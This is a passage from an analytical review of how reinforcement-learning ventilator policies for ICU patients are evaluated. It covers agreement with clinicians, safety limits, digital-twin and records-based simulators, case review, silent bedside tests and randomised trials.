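A policy whose FiO2 settings differ from British clinicians' by 4 percentage points will therefore probably make little difference to the average patient's survival. But clinicians' average FiO2 was 46% in VentAI's MIMIC-III data and 45% in eICU, well above both groups in the trial. Martin and colleagues note that usual care in UK-ROX was more conservative than other countries' practice over the last two decades. The trial doesn't show whether 31% is better or worse than 46%.

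Very high oxygen settings are more worrying. *Heterogeneity of treatment effect*, from January 2025, lists only three trials in critically ill adults that found a difference between oxygen strategies, and all three favoured less oxygen. In the first, HYPERS2S, 442 patients with septic shock got either 100% oxygen for 24 hours or oxygen adjusted to their saturation. The investigators stopped early because more patients were dying on 100%, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. In the second, a single-centre trial of 480 patients, mortality was 11.6% with conservative oxygen and 20.2% with conventional oxygen, but the trial's design drew considerable criticism. The third enrolled 726 patients with COVID-19, and those on the lower oxygen target spent more days alive without life support than those on the higher one.

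The best oxygen target may depend on the diagnosis. *Conservative Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Patients (OXY-BREATHES)*, a meta-analysis, found emerging evidence that less oxygen helps patients with sepsis and patients resuscitated from cardiac arrest, and advised caution in ARDS. A later trial gave the cardiac arrest finding little support. The American College of Cardiology's *LOGICAL* (2026) summarises that trial, which was published in June and enrolled 1,840 unresponsive patients in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. According to MRINZ's *Major International Trial Clarifies Oxygen Therapy After Cardiac Arrest*, 38.2% of patients on conservative oxygen survived with a good functional outcome, compared with 39.7% on liberal oxygen.

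LOGICAL was part of Mega-ROX, the largest ICU oxygen trial so far, with 40,000 patients. The Medical Research Institute of New Zealand (MRINZ, 2026), which leads Mega-ROX, describes it as recently completed. The main outcome is death in hospital, and the overall result had apparently not appeared by early October 2026. In their ANZCTR trial registration, the investigators call it a distinct possibility that conservative oxygen is best for some diagnoses and liberal oxygen for others. If so, an overall difference of zero could hide benefit in one group and harm in another. MRINZ is planning another trial, REVOLUTION, to test whether oxygen targets guided by machine learning improve survival in more than 24,000 patients.

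For now, close agreement or slight disagreement with clinicians about mid-range FiO2 is only weak evidence of how good a policy is. Holding patients at 100% oxygen for a day is stronger evidence against a policy, even if clinicians sometimes did the same.

### Many clinicians, one average

In these comparisons, "the clinician" refers to thousands of people. The eICU data come from 208 hospitals, and the MIMIC-III data come from one hospital over twelve years. Peine and colleagues acknowledge that local hospital policies probably influenced what doctors did.

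In their own summary, mean FiO2 was almost the same in the two databases, but the standard deviation was 5.8 percentage points in MIMIC-III and 23.6 in eICU. For PEEP, the standard deviations were 1.7 and 7.0 cmH2O. Because PEEP can't go below zero, a standard deviation of 7.0 around a mean of 6.3 requires some very high values, and a few of those may be charting errors.

Suppose two hospitals treat equal numbers of patients in the same clinical state. Clinicians at one hospital set a tidal volume of 6 mL/kg, and those at the other set 9. The mean is 7.5, the same as in eICU. A policy that outputs 7.5 for everyone matches the average exactly, although no clinician at either hospital chose it. A policy that always outputs 6, as the first hospital does, agrees with only half the records, but it is the better policy if 6 mL/kg is the better choice for these patients.

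Changes over time have a similar effect. If a hospital's mean tidal volume fell steadily from 10 to 6.6 mL/kg over twelve years, the pooled mean would be 8.3. A policy that outputs 8.3 would match practice in the middle years but would be 1.7 mL/kg above the clinicians' mean by the end.

Disagreement among clinicians also limits how much agreement to expect from a policy. In the earlier example of 644 patients in the same state, two of their clinicians drawn at random have only a 49% chance of having chosen the same volume. A policy that always outputs 6 mL/kg, the most common choice, agrees with the records 62% of the time, so it agrees with clinicians more often than they agree with each other. A policy's agreement figure would be much easier to judge if researchers also reported how often clinicians agree with each other. They can't measure this directly from ordinary records, because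 each patient has only one recorded choice at each step, but they can estimate it from similar patients.

Some recorded settings aren't decisions at all. In UK-ROX, staff collected hourly data on a sample of patients, including 1,252 in the conservative group. Researchers counted 2,271 periods of at least three hours in which those patients' oxygen wasn't adjusted as the protocol required, and recorded the reasons:

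| Reason | Periods | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing issues or lack of awareness | 857 | 38% |
| Other clinical priorities | 413 | 18% |
| Clinical decision to suspend the target | 265 | 12% |
| Response to low blood oxygen | 127 | 6% |
| Not documented | 609 | 27% |

Only 17% of these periods had a documented reason that concerned the patient's own treatment. The table covers departures from a trial protocol, and ordinary care may be different, but it is some of the best available evidence on the earlier argument that clinicians may have had good reasons that aren't in the chart. Sometimes they did, but more often the unit was short of staff, nobody had noticed, or something else was more urgent. The FiO2 settings recorded in those hours therefore partly reflect staffing, which affects any comparison between them and a policy's choices.

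### How a harmful setting passes

In VentAI's test data, clinicians chose 7.5–10 mL/kg in about 62% of decisions and 5–7.5 mL/kg in about 17%. Consider two policies, one that always outputs 9 mL/kg and one that always outputs 6, and suppose those shares also apply to patients with ARDS. Every measure of closeness then favours the wrong policy:

| | Always 9 mL/kg | Always 6 mL/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians' bin | 62% | 17% |
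| KL divergence | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Total variation distance | 38% | 83% |

The real shares for ARDS patients may well differ, since clinicians who recognised ARDS probably lowered the volume. But where they didn't, the guideline volume counts as the unusual choice.

Safeguards such as conservative Q-learning don't steer a policy away from 9 mL/kg, because they penalise rare settings and 9 mL/kg is common. If larger breaths did increase mortality, a policy could learn to avoid them from the outcomes in the data, and VentAI's shift to lower volumes may partly reflect this. A check based on closeness to clinicians' choices would then score the policy worse for avoiding them.

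Comparing a policy with clinicians within subgroups of patients can be more misleading than comparing them overall. The Aachen clinicians gave short patients more millilitres per kilogram than tall ones. A policy that learns this habit will match the clinicians overall and also among short and tall patients separately. A policy that gives everyone 6.5 mL/kg will differ most from the clinicians for the shortest patients, whose recorded volumes are furthest above the target. Subgroup comparisons can't identify patients whom the policy and the clinicians both treat badly.

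### Four cases

Suppose the 57 kg woman has ARDS and a compliance of 30 mL/cmH2O. A tidal volume of 6 mL/kg gives a driving pressure of 11 cmH2O, and 10 mL/kg gives 19. The first is within the usual limit of 15, and the second puts her at serious risk of lung injury. There are four possible results:

| Result | Clinician | Policy | Driving pressure under the policy | Closeness check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
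| Agrees and safe | 6 mL/kg | 6 mL/kg | 11 cmH2O | Correctly passes |
| Agrees and harmful | 10 mL/kg | 10 mL/kg | 19 cmH2O | Wrongly passes |
| Departs and safe | 10 mL/kg | 6 mL/kg | 11 cmH2O | Wrongly flags |
| Departs and harmful | 6 mL/kg | 10 mL/kg | 19 cmH2O | Correctly flags |

The check catches errors that the policy makes and the clinician didn't, including most of the gross failures from earlier sections, such as the unconstrained network often choosing more than 15 mL/kg. It misses every error that the policy shares with the clinician, and it raises a false alarm whenever the policy corrects a clinician's error.

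The Aachen figures give a rough idea of how often this would matter. Suppose that any volume above 8 mL/kg harms an ARDS patient, that all other volumes are safe, and that the check only tests whether the policy and the clinician are on the same side of that line. The check can then catch an excessive volume only where the clinician's own volume was 8 mL/kg or less. For the typical woman in Aachen, that was 55% of measurements, so the check would miss 45% of the policy's excessive volumes and wrongly flag 45% of its safe ones. For the typical man, both error rates would be 24%.

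This calculation assumes that the policy's errors are unrelated to the clinicians'. A policy trained on the clinicians' records will tend to make the same mistakes for the same patients, so the check would probably miss more than calculated. It would be less reliable for the women in this example because their recorded treatment was less reliable.

### Which way the policy departs, and for whom

In the two cases where the policy departs from the clinician, the gap is 4 mL/kg. An average of absolute or squared gaps is the same whether the policy goes above or below the clinician's choice, so researchers should report upward and downward departures separately.

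Choosing a smaller tidal volume than the clinician did is not always safe, though. Suppose the woman has healthy lungs with a compliance of 60 mL/cmH2O, but her blood is dangerously acidic and she needs to clear carbon dioxide quickly. Her clinician sets 8 mL/kg at 26 breaths a minute, which gives 11.9 litres a minute at a driving pressure of 8 cmH2O. A policy that chooses 5 mL/kg at the same rate cuts this to 7.4 litres a minute, and her acidity gets worse. The driving pressure falls to 5 cmH2O, but this hardly benefits her because 8 was already low.

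Whether a tidal volume above 6 mL/kg is harmful also depends on the patient. Going from 6 to 8 mL/kg raises her driving pressure from 6 to 8 cmH2O if her compliance is 60 mL/cmH2O, which is probably harmless. If her compliance is 30, the same change raises it from 11 to just over the usual limit of 15.

*Advances in Imaging and Physiology-Guided Personalized Care in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* argues that clinicians should adjust tidal volume to reduce driving pressure, because lower driving pressure is more strongly associated with survival than low tidal volume itself. However, *The Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome (ARDS)* cites studies in which the link between driving pressure and death may depend on the patient's age or the time since ARDS began. It also notes that ultra-protective ventilation, which uses volumes below the usual range, has not proved superior. A policy that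 outputs 3.5 mL/kg therefore shouldn't get credit just for lowering the volume further.

Most comparisons focus on disagreements, so few people look closely at a 10 mL/kg tidal volume that both the policy and the clinician chose. Developers could catch more of these shared errors by applying the same limits on volume, driving pressure and minute ventilation to all of a policy's outputs, including those that match the clinician's.

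## Testing a disagreement by other means

Agreement statistics show where a policy and a clinician chose differently, but not whose choice was better. To judge that, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on what clinicians usually do. Such evidence can come from fixed clinical limits, which take the least work to apply, or from simulations, case reviews and bedside studies.

### Clinical limits

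Some limits apply to the settings, so a computer can reject a tidal volume of 12 mL/kg before it reaches the patient, whether a clinician or a learned policy chose it. Other limits apply to the patient's physiology, such as the carbon dioxide in the blood, and checking those requires measuring the patient's response after the settings change or predicting it beforehand.

Published limits differ. Yousuf and colleagues worked with physicians to define safe ranges for IntelliLung's reward, while Yu and colleagues used a shorter list to test policies in simulation:

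| Measurement | IntelliLung's reward | Simulation test |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial oxygen pressure (mmHg) | 55–80 | at least 60 |
| Arterial carbon dioxide pressure (mmHg) | 28–55 | at most 60 |
| Blood pH | 7.30–7.45 | no limit |
| Oxygen saturation | 88–96% | no limit |
| Mean arterial blood pressure (mmHg) | 60–109 | no limit |
| Heart rate (per minute) | 70–109 | no limit |
| Peak airway pressure (cmH2O) | no limit | at most 35 |

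A policy's pass rate depends on which limits are used. A patient with a carbon dioxide pressure of 58 mmHg is outside IntelliLung's range but passes the simulation test. A patient with an oxygen pressure of 57 mmHg is within IntelliLung's range but fails the simulation test.

Combining limits into one score can hide a dangerous violation. IntelliLung's reward adds the weights of the measurements in range and divides by the total weight of 12. Blood pH has a weight of 2, and heart rate and blood pressure have a weight of 1 each. A patient whose only out-of-range measurement is a life-threatening pH of 7.10 scores 10/12. A patient with only a heart rate of 65 and a blood pressure of 110 out of range gets the same score, but may be perfectly well. Listing each violation and its size would be better for a safety check.

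Limits can also conflict. Suppose the 57 kg woman's compliance has fallen to 20 mL/cmH2O. Keeping her driving pressure at or below 15 cmH2O limits each breath to 300 mL. If her lungs can't empty properly at more than 30 breaths a minute, she gets at most 9 litres a minute. If she needs 11 litres a minute to keep her carbon dioxide in range, every possible setting breaks a limit, and someone has to decide which limit matters least, because a fixed list doesn't determine that.

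Developers can build limits into a policy so that it never outputs a forbidden setting. This is sensible, but full compliance then shows only that the limits work. Yousuf and colleagues plan to add ventilation guidelines and to work with clinicians to identify unsafe patterns that remain in their data.

### T-CQL and two groups of clinicians

T-CQL (Transformer-based Conservative Q-Learning) has had the most thorough simulation test of any learned ventilator policy so far. Yu and colleagues trained and tested it on data from 11,585 patients in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, covering 994,080 hours of pressure-controlled ventilation divided into two-hour steps. It chooses PEEP, FiO2, respiratory rate, inspiratory pressure and the ratio of inhalation time to exhalation time.

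A transformer is a neural network designed for sequences. T-CQL uses one to process several recent states, so it can distinguish a patient whose saturation has risen to 90% from one whose saturation has fallen to 90%. The input doesn't include the current ventilator settings.

The reward is +1 for survival at 90 days and −1 for death. Each earlier step also has a small reward:

reward = 0.5 × (drop in APACHE II / highest APACHE II) + 0.5 × (drop in driving pressure / highest driving pressure)

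The divisors are the highest values in the data. If the highest driving pressure were 30 cmH2O, lowering a patient's driving pressure from 18 to 12 would earn a reward of 0.1. So would lowering it from 10 to 4, although 4 cmH2O delivers only 200 mL to a patient with a compliance of 50 mL/cmH2O. The APACHE II part may counteract this, because the score includes blood acidity and oxygen.

T-CQL adjusts the usual CQL penalty to the patient by multiplying it by

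α₀ × exp(β × u)

where u is meant to measure the model's uncertainty. The network computes one number for each recent time step, and u is the variance of those numbers. This is an odd measure of uncertainty. A stable patient with a very rare disease could have a low u, while a patient with a common disease whose condition is changing quickly could have a high one. The training loss, as published, also gets smaller when u does, so the network could learn to make u tiny for everyone. T-CQL would then be ordinary CQL with a transformer, unless the code prevents this.

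T-CQL's histograms were the closest to the clinicians'. On the MIMIC test data, it favoured a PEEP of 5–10 cmH2O, an inspiratory pressure of 15–25 cmH2O, an FiO2 of 45–55% and 20–22 breaths a minute.

Yu and colleagues then compared settings on digital twins, with intensivists at the university hospital in Aachen as a second human standard. The Aachen intensivists chose a PEEP of 9–11 cmH2O in 28–29% of two-hour periods and 11–13 cmH2O in about as many. T-CQL set PEEP slightly higher than the MIMIC clinicians did, but closer to their levels than to Aachen's. The researchers call the Aachen approach more aggressive and count T-CQL's closeness to the MIMIC clinicians in its favour. But the twins represent Aachen patients, so T-CQL's settings differed from those of the clinicians who treat such patients.

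### Results on 98 digital twins

Each twin is a set of equations for airflow, gas exchange and blood flow. Yu and colleagues drew its starting values, such as lung compliance and airway resistance, from ranges calibrated to Aachen patients. The policy chooses settings, the equations give the resulting blood gases and pressures, and the policy chooses again. Each state therefore follows from the policy's own earlier choices, which is not the case in the hospital records.

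The table shows the results next to the estimates from fitted Q evaluation (FQE) on the MIMIC data. "DeepVent" here is a version of CQL that the researchers trained for pressure control. All the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of twins, so the table gives counts:

| Policy | FQE score | Twins within all limits | Twins with reduced driving pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC clinicians | 0.46 | 43 of 98 (43.9%) | 37 |
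| BCQ | 0.63 | 41 of 98 (41.8%) | 40 |
| DeepVent (CQL) | 0.79 | 34 of 98 (34.7%) | 33 |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 47 of 98 (48.0%) | 44 |

T-CQL ranked first on both FQE and the twin test, but the twin test reversed the FQE ranking of the other three. DeepVent scored well above clinicians on FQE, yet it kept nine fewer twins within the limits than they did. The researchers see this as a key weakness of evaluating policies on old records.

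They are probably right to distrust the FQE scores. The accompanying mortality score falls from 0.27 for clinicians to 0.16 for T-CQL. If that drop meant 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, the benefit would be larger than the ARDS Network trial found for halving tidal volumes from 12 to 6 mL/kg.

But FQE and the twin test measure different things, so a policy could do well on one and badly on the other without either test being faulty. FQE estimates a return based mostly on survival for patients in the MIMIC records. The twin test checks two blood gases and a pressure in models of patients from another country.

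T-CQL's lead over the clinicians could also be due to chance. Both policies ran on the same twins, so only the twins on which they differed count. In the best case for T-CQL, they differed on four twins and T-CQL did better on all four, but four coin tosses land the same way one time in eight. The nine-twin gap between DeepVent and the clinicians is stronger evidence if they differed on only those nine, since nine tosses land the same way one time in 256. If they differed on 29 twins and DeepVent did better on 10 of them, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 14% of the time. The paper's standard deviations can't be used to check this, because they describe variation between five runs, not between patients.

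Even T-CQL failed on 51 of the 98 twins. It would help to know whether any settings could have kept those 51 within the limits, which is fairly easy to check in a simulator. T-CQL's 47 successes would be an excellent result if a search found safe settings for only 50 twins, but if it found them for 95, every policy in the table did badly.

### What the simulator contributes

Under pressure control, peak pressure follows from the settings, so a simple rule could enforce the peak pressure limit without a simulator. Yu and colleagues also approximate driving pressure as peak pressure minus PEEP, so a policy can reduce it just by choosing a lower pressure. The simulator is useful mainly for predicting whether oxygen and carbon dioxide stay acceptable after that change.

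The driving pressure result also favours policies trained to reduce driving pressure, which is half of T-CQL's intermediate reward. T-CQL's advantage is also smaller than it looks if the last column counts only twins that met the limits, as the researchers' description suggests. In that case, driving pressure fell in 44 of the 47 twins that met the limits under T-CQL, 40 of 41 under BCQ and 33 of 34 under DeepVent.

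The choice of limits could also affect the ranking. The peak pressure limit was 35 cmH2O, although the usual lung-protective target for plateau pressure is below 30. Under pressure control, these two pressures can be close. Repeating the test with a limit of 30 would show whether T-CQL still ranks first.

T-CQL's inputs include the white blood cell count, kidney function and platelets. A model of the heart and lungs doesn't obviously generate these, so they may stay fixed while the simulated patient's breathing changes. The policy could then receive a combination of values that no real patient has.

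Researchers can check the equations against measurements. *Digital Twins of Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure Patients Suggest a Mechanistic Basis* did this for the same research group's digital twins, using data from patients who were getting breathing support without a tube. Average errors were about 1% for oxygen and carbon dioxide. For tidal volume, they were 6% before a trial of non-invasive ventilation and 10% after two hours of it, with average biases of 41 and 87 mL. For the 57 kg woman, 87 mL is 1.5 mL/kg, nearly as much as VentAI's average shift from clinicians' choices. The study's patients were breathing for themselves, so the errors may differ under full ventilation.

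Reproducing measurements used for calibration is easier than predicting the response to a new setting. *Predicting global and regional respiratory response in ARDS patients* compared a different lung model with measurements at several PEEP levels in ten patients. The typical error was 53 mL for tidal volume and 1.3 mbar (about 1.4 cmH2O) for airway driving pressure. That is encouraging, but when the model predicts a driving pressure of 14 cmH2O, the actual pressure could easily be 15 or more. Ten patients are also too few to cover the variety in an ICU.

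None of this tests long-term outcomes. Keeping a twin's blood gases within limits is not evidence that a real patient would survive pneumonia.

### A simulator made of past patients

Some simulators use records instead of equations. Chang and Kuo (2026) built one from MIMIC-IV in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*. It takes a patient's age, sex, heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, along with the last few hours of measurements and settings. It finds the 100 most similar recorded situations, keeps those in which clinicians chose the same settings as the policy, and uses what happened next to predict the patient's next state. If there are none left, it labels the policy's choice anomalous and ends the simulation.

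This is safer than the matching method of Lee, Mahendra and Aswani, whose formula can treat a patient with no matches as average. But it also flags legitimate rare choices. If clinicians make a choice for 1% of such patients, about 37% of random samples of 100 will not include it. Chang and Kuo acknowledge this problem, estimating that their variables allow 5 × 10¹³ possible observations, while the simulator has 368,169 recorded examples.

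The policies set only FiO2 and respiratory rate, so the benchmark doesn't test whether tidal volume, PEEP or driving pressure is safe. A simulated patient succeeds by meeting criteria for removing the breathing tube for six hours in a row. The guideline behind them requires a breathing rate of at most 30, a heart rate of at most 130, and a saturation of at least 88% on no more than 50% oxygen. Chang and Kuo compared seven learned policies with one that reproduces the physicians' recorded pattern of choices. For the sickest patients in the MIMIC test, these were some of the results:

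| Policy | Met the criteria | Stopped for an anomalous choice | Average time to meet the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 39% | 2% | 55 hours |
| Behaviour cloning | 92% | 8% | 20 hours |
| BCQ | 94% | 6% | 16 hours |
| CQL | 95% | 5% | 17 hours |
| DDQN | 95% | 5% | 16 hours |

Chang and Kuo conclude that learned policies outperform physicians. This is hard to believe because, in their results, a behaviour cloning policy that only imitates physicians outperforms them by 53 percentage points, while the best policies do so by 56.

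A likely explanation is that the clone is more consistent. The physician policy comes from the observed distribution of choices, while the clone tends to pick the most common one. Suppose physicians keep FiO2 at or below 50% in 80% of hours for some type of patient. If the simulation draws each hour's choice independently, it will keep FiO2 that low for six hours in a row only 26% of the time, while a policy that always picks the most common choice will do it every time. Real physicians usually leave the ventilator settings unchanged, so independent draws could make them look much more erratic than they are.

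The table is also odd in that each learned policy's successes and anomalous choices add up to 100%. This means that every patient became ready to come off the ventilator within the simulation's 120-hour limit unless the policy made an anomalous choice. Under the physician policy, 59% of the same group failed for other reasons. Consistent FiO2 and rate settings seem unlikely to make practically every very sick patient ready to come off the ventilator, so the readiness criteria probably depend too much on a setting that the policy controls.

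The simulator is better at exposing gross failures. One algorithm, soft actor-critic, met the criteria in 94% of the sickest simulated patients after training on MIMIC data, but in only 7% after training on eICU data. In the second case, 69% of its simulations ended with an anomalous choice. The simulator also revealed that an early version of the behaviour-cloning policy cut FiO2 from 90–100% to 35–40% while saturation was falling.

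A simulator built from records also has the same gaps as the records, including what clinicians saw but never charted, so it may wrongly predict that extra oxygen makes patients worse. A simulator built from gas exchange equations doesn't have that problem, but it can be wrong in other ways. The evidence for the policy is therefore stronger when its choice does better than the clinician's in both kinds of simulator than when it does better in only one.

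### Asking clinicians about individual cases

Case review adds information that the policy never had. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, tried it on the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy published in 2018 that chooses doses of fluids and vasopressors. They rebuilt the policy from 20,090 ICU admissions and looked for two warning signs: treatment far more aggressive than clinicians usually gave, and predicted outcomes far better than the real ones. For each sign, they then read one patient's full notes.

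The first patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. In her state, clinicians most often gave 30 mL of fluid over four hours, barely enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy's output was 848 mL and a vasopressor. She had already shown signs of fluid in her lungs, so the extra fluid would probably have harmed her. In two of five simulated courses, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor, which the reviewers considered implausible.

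The records show why the policy recommended the aggressive treatment. Clinicians had chosen it only 6 times out of 632, and all six patients survived. With the usual treatment, 148 of 161 patients (92%) survived. If the aggressive treatment had the same survival rate, there would still be about a 60% chance of all six patients surviving.

The second patient had advanced lung cancer and died. All five simulations predicted that he would be alive after 90 days, with no treatment except limited fluids and vasopressors. The model had no information about the cancer. His doctors and family also eventually chose comfort care, while the policy was still maximising survival.

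Ji and colleagues went back to the full data to see how common such errors are, because two extreme cases can't show that. In the 100 states where the policy's choice was rarest, clinicians had made that choice an average of about six times per state. The usual treatment in 99 of those states included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87. Among simulated patients who left intensive care and survived, 53% were on a vasopressor at the end, compared with 5% in the training records.

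They traced part of this to how the data were prepared. Records stopped after 20 time steps, and patients still in intensive care at that point went straight to "survived" or "died", so the model learned that a critically ill patient's stay might suddenly end. A histogram of doses would not have shown this, and ventilator records cut off at 72 hours could cause the same problem.

The reviewers knew which treatment came from the model and how each patient fared. That is fine for finding bugs but not for judging whose choice was better. To judge that, reviewers could be given the chart only up to the decision, with the two settings unlabelled and in random order. The settings would need rounding first, since a tidal volume of 6.37 mL/kg obviously came from a computer. The review should also include some cases where the policy and clinician agreed, so that reviewers can reject both.

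Blinded review needs a fair number of cases. If reviewers preferred the policy in 12 of 20 cases, that would be weak evidence, because a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about 25% of the time. A preference in 120 of 200 cases would be stronger evidence, because a coin gives at least 120 heads in 200 tosses only about 0.3% of the time. Reviewers may also share the habits of the recorded clinicians. If they are used to tidal volumes of 8 mL/kg, they may mark down a policy for choosing 6 mL/kg.

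Whether clinicians accept advice is a separate question. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes an interactive display for studying this, which shows patient histories alongside the AI Clinician's recommendations.

### Running a policy at the bedside without using its advice

In a silent test, a policy runs on live patients' data but staff don't see its output, so nobody's treatment changes. The developers learn whether the policy works with real inputs, including blood results that arrive late. Staff can also explain a disagreement the same day, while they still remember the patient. But like the records, a silent test can't show how patients would respond to the policy's settings, because they get only the clinicians' settings.

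IntelliLung's prospective study is the closest to this stage, but it has not reported results. Yousuf and colleagues originally announced it for Germany, Spain and Poland, and it now includes Italy. Syfrah (2024) reproduces the registry entry, last updated in April 2026, which gives a start date of May 2025, a planned end in December 2027 and a target of 530 patients. Sites in Dresden, Warsaw and Sabadell were recruiting, while Genoa and Madrid had not started. The project's official progress report, CORDIS's *Intelligent Lung Support for Mechanically Ventilated Patients in the Intensive Care Unit*, runs up to August 2025 and mentions only that recruitment had begun at the lead site.

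According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, the study's primary outcome is the share of running time during which the settings chosen by staff are the same as IntelliLung's recommendations. The study repeats, with new patients, a comparison that researchers have made for years with old records.

The meaning of agreement will depend on whether clinicians can see the system's advice. Yousuf and colleagues describe IntelliLung as an advisory system whose suggestions clinicians explicitly accept or reject. If clinicians see the advice during the study, agreement may rise because they follow it, whereas if they don't, it measures how similar their own choices are to the system's. The researchers will also need to define what counts as the same choice, since a policy that outputs a PEEP of 6.5 cmH2O will rarely match a clinician exactly.

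### Randomised comparisons with staff

In a randomised trial, only chance can put more of the sicker patients in one group. Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which every reinforcement learning system for critically ill patients still relied on old records for evaluation. The trials below tested other kinds of automation, so they are not evidence for offline-learned policies, but they show what a direct comparison involves.

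In *A randomized control trial evaluating the advice of a physiological-model/digital twin-based decision*, Patel, Mumby and colleagues (2024) tested a system that fits a physiological model to each patient and recommends ventilator settings but doesn't control the ventilator. They enrolled 95 patients with ARDS at three ICUs in Britain, France and Austria. All were connected to the system, but in the control group the advice was off and doctors couldn't see the system's data. This is a good design because attaching a new device can change how closely staff watch a patient.

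Average driving pressure was 13.8 cmH2O with advice and 13.7 without. After adjustment, it was 0.34 lower with advice, with a confidence interval from 2.22 lower to 1.54 higher. The trial's target, a reduction of 2 cmH2O, is just inside that interval, so the result doesn't rule it out. The analysis included only 67 patients. Some of the rest had spent the whole time on a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, and others had no usable measurement.

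Staff applied about 60% of the advice. They changed the respiratory rate a median of 2.3 times a day with the advice and 0.9 times without it, so the system altered treatment. Some secondary results favoured it. The abstract reports better carbon dioxide clearance in one ventilation mode, but that result comes from a subgroup chosen after the trial. Across all patients, the difference could be due to chance.

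A much larger difference appeared in a trial of automated oxygen adjustment published in August 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 300 patients at four American hospitals to manual adjustment or to a device that adjusted the flow continuously. Patients with the device spent 85% of their time in the target range, compared with 63% for the others, a difference of about five hours a day.

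Adjusting oxygen automatically is an easier problem than setting a ventilator. The device has one clear target and gets constant feedback, and no nurse can adjust one patient's oxygen all day. Time in range is also exactly what the device is designed to increase. It is unclear whether more time in range saves lives, especially since a lower oxygen target made little difference to deaths in UK-ROX.

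A trial measuring mortality would have to be far larger. Researchers would need about 7,800 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 35% to 32%, and about 22,000 if staff followed only 60% of the advice and the benefit shrank in proportion.
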